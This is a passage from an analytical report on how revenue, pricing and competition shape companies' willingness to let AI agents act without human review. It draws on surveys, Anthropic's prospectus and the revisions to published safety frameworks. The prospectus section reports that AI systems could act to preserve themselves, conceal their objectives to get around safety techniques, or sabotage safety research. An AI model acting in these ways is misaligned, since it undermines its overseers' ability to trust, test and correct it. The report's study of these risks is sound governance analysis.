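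Lazzaro (2026) found in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* that Adobe, Freeport-McMoRan, Kyndryl and Salesforce were learning to get a financial return from agents by using fewer, more targeted deployments. Targeted deployments could raise the safety margin even if the companies review the agents' work less, because narrow work is easier to test.

### Releasing changes without human review

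Surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat asked more directly whether companies would let an autonomous agent release a code or system change based on automated test results alone, without human review. Respondents could say that their company already allowed this for low-risk agents, was building towards it within 12 months, or ruled it out for the foreseeable future. The June figures below come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, and the July and August figures come from *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026).

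| Survey in 2026 | People surveyed | Who the percentages cover | Allow or plan release without review | Expect to keep review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | Everyone | 66% | 22% |
| July | 108 | Companies with autonomous agents | 75% | 20% |
| August | 140 | Companies with autonomous agents | 56% | 42% |
| August | 140 | Everyone | 47% | 35% |

The apparent rise from June to July may be entirely due to a change in who the percentages cover. The June answers shown here add up to 88%. If the other 12% had no autonomous agents, the June figure for companies with agents would also be 75%.

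The fall from 75% to 56% is too large to be ordinary sampling error. If both samples were random, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 7 to 31 points. Plumb also found a fall from 88% to 61% among people with the final say on AI purchases, but that group had fewer than 50 people in July and fewer than 75 in August.

But the samples were not random. VentureBeat readers and panel members chose whether to answer, and different people answered each time. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely change tools that quickly, so part of both changes probably came from asking different companies.

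Most of the decline was among respondents whose companies were still building towards release without review. Their share of all respondents fell from 33% to 20% between June and August, while the share whose companies already allowed some release without review fell from 34% to 27%. Plumb notes that the data do not establish why companies became more cautious. The published results also do not compare companies that had good returns with those that had poor ones.

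The June survey gives better evidence on whether companies go beyond what testing supports. In it, 5% of respondents said they fully trusted automated evaluation, yet 34% worked for companies that already allowed some release without review, so at least 29% worked for companies that relied on tests the respondents themselves did not fully trust. Half reported that an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers.

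Some of this is probably premature autonomy, but the survey cannot show how much. The permission applied to low-risk agents, and if a company can reverse a change in minutes, even an imperfect test may put the safety margin above 1. VentureBeat did not ask what failure rates the companies had ruled out.

In July, 49% of respondents reported a failure of this kind, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), by the consultancy Renascence. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that companies with such failures were the most likely to remove human review, and concluded that failures speed up the move to autonomy. Renascence blamed misplaced confidence in testing. That explanation fits the findings poorly, because companies with failures trusted automated tests less than the others did.

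A simpler explanation is that companies with many agents have more failures and also want more autonomy. If each agent has a 5% chance of causing a visible failure in a year, a company with two agents has about a 10% chance of at least one failure, and a company with 20 has a 64% chance. Failures and the desire for autonomy would then be positively correlated even if every failure made a company slightly more cautious.

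### Rescue or retreat

Companies with poor returns from AI might give it more autonomy to improve them, or they might cut back. The surveys provide better evidence that they cut back. When KPMG asked leaders what they had done about high costs, almost half said they had slowed or narrowed their use of agents. None of the surveys reported how many companies had removed human review because returns were poor. The argument that companies would extend autonomy is based on business plans that assumed little review and on budgets that keep growing.

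Disappointed companies could still be dropping review often enough to matter. If one in ten did, KPMG's figures could be exactly the same, because a company can narrow its use of agents and also stop checking the ones it keeps.

Full autonomy seems to be rare. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software and found that 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that needed no human oversight. Bain & Company's figure a year later was 7%, but it covered only agents in production, so the two figures do not show a decline.

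*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, gives a reason to doubt that dropping review would fix poor returns. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. McKinsey's results fit this view. Nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. Tinkoff and colleagues also see an organisation's ability to absorb change as increasingly the limiting factor.

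If this is right, removing approvals from an otherwise unchanged process will often achieve little. An agent that drafts a contract in one minute instead of ten does not speed up a sale if the legal department still meets once a week. But managers act on what they believe will help, so they may remove approvals anyway.

Human review can also be one of the organisational obstacles. Bain & Company counts redundant approvals among the problems companies should fix before deploying AI. A company that redesigns its work may therefore remove checks for reasons unrelated to disappointing returns. Whether this is safe depends on the task. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, so testing may justify autonomy for some software changes long before it does for advice to customers.

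### A study that could establish cause

These surveys compare different companies at a single point in time, or different groups of people at two points in time. A company's size, managers and type of work can affect both its returns and its willingness to trust agents, so a correlation between returns and trust would not show that one caused the other.

McKinsey already has some of the data for a better test. Tinkoff and colleagues checked that their findings held among the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026. McKinsey could also use those people's answers to test whether companies with no profit from AI in 2025 expanded their use of agents faster than others over the following year. In that comparison, the disappointing profits would come before the expansion, though the survey measures how widely companies use agents rather than which actions people approve.

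A panel study, which follows the same companies over time, could do more. It would recruit companies before their first results came in and record:

- the return each company expected, and by when;
- the actual return each quarter, taken from its accounts;
- every change in its agents' permissions, taken from software logs;
- the test results it held on the day of each change;
- its cash reserves, its rivals' releases and any new models it adopted;
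- the projects it cancelled.

Surveys should include engineers as well as executives. Monte Carlo (2026), a software vendor, surveyed 260 people and describes a significant gap between the leaders who set deployment timelines and the people who build the agents. The academic study *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) shows that builders will take part. It collected 306 survey responses and studied 20 teams with agents in real use.

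A study that followed about 340 companies for a year might be large enough. Suppose that in a typical quarter 10% of companies meeting their targets give AI more autonomy without new test results, compared with 15% of those falling short. Researchers would need about 680 quarterly observations of each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 340 companies would provide roughly that many if half of them fell short. The study would need more companies if each one behaved much the same from quarter to quarter.

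Even with panel data, researchers could mistake a bad agent for a cautious company, because an agent that makes many errors both lowers returns and gives managers a reason to keep reviewing its work. To avoid this mistake, researchers would need returns to change for a reason unrelated to the agent's quality. For example, a software supplier might raise its fixed annual fee for every customer as each contract renews. Companies that renew in January would see their returns fall eight months before those that renew in September.

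In the simplest economic model, the higher fee might lead a company to cancel a project but never to drop review. If the companies that renewed in January gave AI more autonomy sooner, without better test results, disappointing returns would be the likely cause. If they only cancelled more projects, disappointing returns would be a poor explanation for why companies grant autonomy too early.

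## Sellers' accounts, prices and warnings to investors

A company that sells AI agents can do well even if its customers have not yet seen a return. How much it gains from giving those agents more autonomy depends on whether it charges for access, computation or finished work.

### How autonomy turns into revenue

Under per-seat pricing, a customer pays a fixed fee for each employee who uses the product. A company with 50 users at $100 each pays $5,000 a month whether its agents work for ten hours or a thousand. The seller pays for the computing, so it can lose money on a customer that leaves agents running all night. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for its subscribers because some had kept Claude Code running around the clock. It said one subscriber had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. Longer runs bring the seller no extra revenue directly,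 though they may persuade subscribers to renew or to buy a more expensive plan.

Usage-based pricing reverses this incentive. Suppose an agent uses $5 worth of tokens for each hour it works. If it spends half of an eight-hour day waiting for approvals, the seller earns $20. If it never has to wait, the seller earns $40, or $120 if it works all 24 hours.

Most office workers' use of AI is still far below that level. Anthropic's customers pay less than $75 a month on average for each employee who uses its enterprise product for work other than coding, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). At $5 an hour, $75 would buy 15 hours of an agent's time. To earn much more from these employees, Anthropic needs them to give its agents more tasks or longer ones.

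Cheaper models add to that need. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer that switched models would have to run two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before. But the research firm Forrester notes in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that some organisations have already pulled back from Claude Code because of its running costs.

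Under outcome-based pricing, the seller earns money only when no person has to step in. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, introduced its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved query. On 1,000 queries, the seller earns $594 if the agent resolves 60% and $693 if it resolves 70%, so it forgoes $0.99 each time the agent hands a query to a person. Profit rises proportionally more than revenue, because the seller pays for computing on every query. If computing costs 20 cents per query, profit rises by a quarter, from $394 to $493.

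Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has priced its Agentforce agents in several ways. In 2024 it charged $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem. In 2025 it added a price of $0.10 per action, such as looking up an order, and plans starting at $125 per user per month. The table compares these prices with Intercom's for a customer with ten users and 1,000 queries a month, assuming the agent takes five actions to resolve a query and three before handing one off.

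| Price | Seller's revenue if the agent resolves 60% | Seller's revenue if it resolves 70% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 per user | $1,250 | $1,250 | $0 |
| $2 per conversation | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $0.10 per action | $420 | $440 | $20 |
| $0.99 per resolved query | $594 | $693 | $99 |

The buyer often has its own, even stronger reason than the seller to avoid hand-offs. If each hand-off takes $6 of an employee's time, having the AI resolve another 100 queries saves the buyer $600 and adds $99 in fees.

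The seller's and the buyer's interests diverge when the agent gives a wrong answer. Under Intercom's definition, an agent has resolved a query if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. The second test also counts customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer. If ten of the extra 100 resolutions are like this, the seller still collects $9.90 for them, while the harm falls on the buyer and its customers.

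A contract can correct this by making the seller bear more of the harm from wrong answers. Refunding the fee alone would still leave the seller little to lose by letting the agent guess. Ignoring computing costs, if the seller also had to pay $10 for each wrong answer, it would profit on average only from answers with less than about a 9% chance of error. It would then want the agent to pass more of the doubtful queries to a person.

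### Fast growth and long commitments

Anthropic published detailed accounts in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. The figures below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), with the first quarter worked out from the half-year totals.

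| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Not given | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, so "weak returns" does not describe the company. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs more than computing under its long contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes most of it to an accounting charge on notes that had risen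 in value.

Much of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much. They may have given agents longer tasks, assigned more tasks or signed up more employees, and the figure does not separate these.

It is also hard to tell how much of the revenue comes from coding agents, the products with the longest unsupervised runs. In June, PitchBook (2026) put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and Anthropic's at $47 billion, which would make the share about 5%. But Anthropic had already reported the $2.5 billion in February, when its total was about $14 billion, so the share then was about 18%. Neither calculation includes coding tools that other companies build on Anthropic's models.

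OpenAI's revenue has also grown quickly. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected annualised revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a year) to pass $20 billion by the end of the year. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

The pressure on these companies comes from what they have promised to spend. Anthropic's commitments total about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

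Spread evenly over 20 years, Anthropic's stated commitments would cost about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue. If that revenue fell by half, it would not cover the average payment. The actual payments will vary from year to year, but a company with such contracts depends on demand staying high for many years.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover more than three years of average payments with no revenue. The economic models in which firms drop review because they are short of cash or close to insolvency therefore fit Anthropic poorly at present.

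Long contracts for computing capacity can still increase the reward for selling autonomy. A seller owes the money whether or not anyone uses the computers, so revenue from agent work on otherwise idle computers is almost all profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic lacked capacity and had to buy more at high prices, so longer agent runs would have used computing that it needed for other customers. Its incentive to sell autonomy should grow as the capacity it has ordered comes into service.

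The large technology companies are building much of that capacity. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, published by Fortune in October 2026, lists capital spending plans for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together, the four spent about $410 billion in 2025. They have other large businesses to support them, and they recover some of their spending by renting capacity to AI companies. Anthropic alone has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business.

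Google is also one of Anthropic's main rivals. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of the AI company xAI, in June, but warned that the lead might not last because Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand. OpenAI filed for a share sale a week after Anthropic. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Nolan reads this as a hint of pressure from cheaper competitors.

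Rivalry also gives Anthropic a reason to rely more on AI inside the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, which is the behaviour the race models predict.

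### What Anthropic tells investors about autonomy

Anthropic devotes more than 90 pages of its prospectus to risks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It says this could happen because the systems' goals differ from what people intended, because people made mistakes in specifying those goals, or because the systems act to preserve themselves. It adds that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them.

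Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's own use of agents. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do an increasing amount of its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that if these models were misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. Anthropic also writes that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

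Such a decline in test reliability would reduce the safety margin even if the models behaved no worse, because the tests would rule out fewer possible failure rates. Anthropic would then need to add review or find better tests to keep the same margin.

Anthropic also warned that AI progress could outrun its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The November 2 amendment stated more specifically that the company might "imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically accelerating progress. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

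These passages show that Anthropic's managers know autonomy could go beyond what testing supports. They are poor evidence that it already has, or of how likely the company thinks this is. Companies list possible dangers partly to protect themselves from investors who might later sue, so a list can be long because the product is dangerous or because the lawyers are cautious. SpaceX's list ran to 38 pages. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still played the danger down, because it mentions threats to human survival only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

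Anthropic acknowledges to investors that human oversight can fail under pressure to improve productivity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) by Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University. This warning is close to what critics suspect about commercial pressure, but Anthropic describes the process in general terms and gives no example of it happening.

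Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would have to state who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. That information would be far more useful for estimating safety margins than a list of possible disasters.

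Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described the possible legal risk from Anthropic's agents as vast and unknown. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company does not know who would be liable when an agent causes harm while acting for a user, or how far its contracts would protect it. It also doubts that insurers could cover the largest accidents. Developers will have more reason to keep review in place if courts make them bear more of the losses, but a developer that expects customers to bear the losses has less reason to wait for the courts to decide.

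### Safety as a selling point and as a cost

Safety can also bring in revenue. Ortutay describes how Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its attention to safety. The company tells investors that any safety controversy, "regardless of fault or frequency", could badly damage its business. A seller with this reputation may lose customers after an accident, even if it never pays compensation.

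Anthropic also warns that a serious incident involving any leading developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. As in Gan's race model, each company's accidents would then partly harm its rivals. Protecting its reputation gives Anthropic a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than if it bore all the damage from its own accidents.

Reputation is also a better safeguard against failures that people notice, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, than against those they don't. If an agent leaves a subtle security flaw in the code, people may not trace it back to the agent or to a decision to stop reviewing its work.

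Anthropic also tells investors that safety may reduce its sales. It supports regulation that could "limit our product development or deployment flexibility" and slow its growth relative to competitors. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, doubts that the company is giving up much. He argues that it wants to keep control of regulation, and notes that it endorsed a California safety law far weaker than an earlier bill it had opposed. Regulation that binds every developer would also reduce the commercial cost of being careful, so a company can support it out of self-interest.

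Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a dispute with the US government could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, Nolan reports. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

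This is the clearest case in Anthropic's disclosures of a seller limiting autonomy at a financial cost. It concerns weapons, where the possible harm is extreme and the principle is easy to explain to the public. A decision about how often a coding agent should ask for approval attracts much less attention, and a company that accepts a loss over weapons may still let revenue guide that decision.

### Who can put safety before profit

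Anthropic's legal form is meant to make such choices possible. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that does not have to put shareholders' profits first. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

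Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An outsider whose records an agent deleted therefore cannot use the duty to challenge the decision to let the agent work alone. Even shareholders will find it hard to challenge directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, whichever way they struck the balance.

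The voting rules do more to protect the company from impatient investors:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- A company controlled by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.
- Ordinary investors will share the remaining votes, and some shares carry no vote at all.

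If Anthropic misses its revenue targets for a year, investors can sell their shares and push the price down, but they cannot vote out the board. The special shares held by the Trust and the founders' company carry no right to profits. This arrangement should make disappointing results less likely to lead to hasty decisions than at a company whose shareholders can replace its directors.

This protection may be limited. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, so for now the founders largely run the company. The Trust will gain control once enough founders leave, but he regards it as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Founders and employees also own shares, which are worth more if the company grows faster.

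The structure also cannot release Anthropic from its contracts. Patient directors may ignore a falling share price, but the company must still pay for the computing it has ordered. If revenue fell far enough, suppliers could put the board under the kind of financial pressure that the voting rules protect it from. Forrester expects the share sale itself to force Anthropic to choose between pursuing its plans for new products, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results for public investors.

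Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first in an annual series meant to show how well the company serves its public purpose. It sets out five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the Trust. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, promises "concrete proof of our progress". Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures on its public duties describe effort rather than results. One useful result to publish would be the failure rate the company had ruled out before each expansion of its agents' autonomy.

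### From incentives to decisions

A company's accounts can establish little about its motives, as Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code shows. The change took effect on August 14, 2026, six weeks after the end of a quarter in which the company more than doubled its revenue and made an operating profit, so poor results for that quarter cannot explain the decision. Managers may have seen growth slowing in July, but quarterly accounts do not show what they knew that month.

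The prices are not clear evidence of a revenue motive either. The change applied to individual and team plans, which Anthropic sells mainly for fixed monthly fees with limits on use. Longer runs on those plans earned Anthropic little unless subscribers upgraded or paid for extra use, and they used computing capacity when the company was short of it. If Anthropic had wanted only to sell more tokens, starting with customers who pay by the token would have made more sense.

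Competition fits the timing better than disappointing returns. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because customers disliked some of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic was making money but losing ground when it widened autonomy, so its case can help separate the two explanations. But this is one decision by one company, and Anthropic also had new safety results to justify the change.

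The House committee could link financial pressure to safety decisions at Boeing because it had the company's contracts and emails. The equivalent evidence at an AI company would be a forecast of the revenue from a new default setting and the test results managers had when they approved it, neither of which has to appear in a prospectus.

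## Published deployment policies and how they have changed

Leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards their most capable models need before release or internal use. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and noted that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. Comparing successive versions of a framework shows which promises a company has weakened and what reasons it gave.

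### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It covers four dangers:

- help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- help with inventing new ones;
- sabotage by AI systems that have access to sensitive assets;
- automated research that dramatically speeds up progress in fields such as AI itself.

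Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering its models' abilities, its safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy no longer lists the specific controls that future models will need. Anthropic found such lists too rigid and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about risk.

Anthropic must publish an analysis of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish one after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. An internal agent could therefore work for weeks before outsiders see any analysis. However, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on a review before internal deployment.

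The policy comes closest to addressing autonomy when it covers internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February says that the company used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before its release, in some settings without human operators. The company would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex tasks and people reviewed their work closely, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight. It rated the actual risk "very low but not negligible". Outsiders can't work out a safety margin from the report because this rating isn't a number they can compare with a tolerable failure rate.

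The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. Until it did, the framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model that reached Critical capability.

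That gap became important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was therefore settling the safeguards for its highest risk level when it already had a valuable product whose release depended on them. It has since released Astra.

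OpenAI had also announced in August that it was rewriting the whole framework, because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

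Google DeepMind introduced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before launching it externally. The third version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

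### Who can halt a release

At all three companies, the people who approve a release work for the company that will sell the model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. They then report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

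The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already create. The policy does not specify who judges whether a case depends "heavily" on this argument.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can reject the advice, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies judge whether a safety case is good enough.

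The power to object also depends on who can see all the risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company described this as streamlining before a share sale. OpenAI then denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. If so, one person still sees all the risks, but that person is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

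Anthropic gives its employees some means of objecting. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Reports. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received these reports. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) argues that authority to stop a launch is of little use without the money to sustain a delay. He suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch, including the continuing computing bills and the effect on executives' pay. He also proposes that anyone who overrides a pause should have to give their name and reasons before the release. Finally, he asks how Anthropic would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the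 Trust, since the policy gives no procedure for doing so.

Governments have only limited power to enforce these promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law may also discourage developers from making firm commitments, since they can be fined for breaking them.

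### Promises that depend on rivals

Under its 2025 revision, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk.

Part of that contrast comes from a change in definitions. The 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the 2025 thresholds apply to what a model can do before safeguards. A model with High capability and good safeguards might have passed under both versions. But the provision about rivals did loosen the policy, because it allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards for a reason unrelated to its own model.

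*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news article, attributed the change to growing pressure on developers to deploy quickly, and recalled accusations that OpenAI had already lowered its standards. OpenAI said that if it adjusted its safeguards, it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

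Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the original version, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

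Anthropic's original promise also had an exception, which widened with each major revision until it became the general policy. In 2023, Anthropic said it could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly developing AI. By version 2.2, it said it might lower its safeguards if any frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

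The argument is plausible, but it also protects Anthropic's sales. Its strength depends on how much influence a developer loses by falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company push others to copy them. But he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes this as a reason not to run the Race to the Top and the commercial race at once, since the commercial race also makes others go faster.

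Arguments from marginal risk have a further weakness when several companies use them. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 2% chance of disaster each year, and each additional model adds 0.2 percentage points. Five other developers can each truthfully say they add little risk, but together they raise the chance to 3%. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when its own contribution is small.

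Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to cut safety measures is greatest. Anthropic remains free to pause in that case and says it would strongly consider doing so.

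GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, warns that other developers may now weaken their own commitments. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union used these frameworks as a basis for rules, so a weaker framework could influence later laws.

These revisions are the clearest written evidence that competition affects safety commitments, because Anthropic cites other developers' conduct as the reason for them. They do little to support the claim about disappointing returns, since Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $14 billion and rising quickly in the month it dropped the promise.

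### Shorter tests and moving thresholds

A company can also keep its policy but spend less time on testing. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time.

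OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. This is a reasonable answer when testers already know which failure to look for, because under the rule of three, 7,500 independent tests provide the same evidence whether they take one week or six months. Automated tests are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought of, and a week would not have been long enough to make the discoveries that took GPT-4's testers two months. The report concerns models that are now long out of date, so it does not show how OpenAI tests today.

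Since developers write their own thresholds, they can also change them as their models get closer. Several of Anthropic's revisions invite this suspicion:

- In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said that frequent deadlines had crowded out more thorough testing, and admitted that it had finished one round three days late.
- In May 2025 it dropped protection against some insiders from a security standard, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees who might steal a model.
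- On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.
- In July 2026 it specified that the new version of that threshold would not apply if AI greatly accelerated research but overall progress stayed steady for other reasons.

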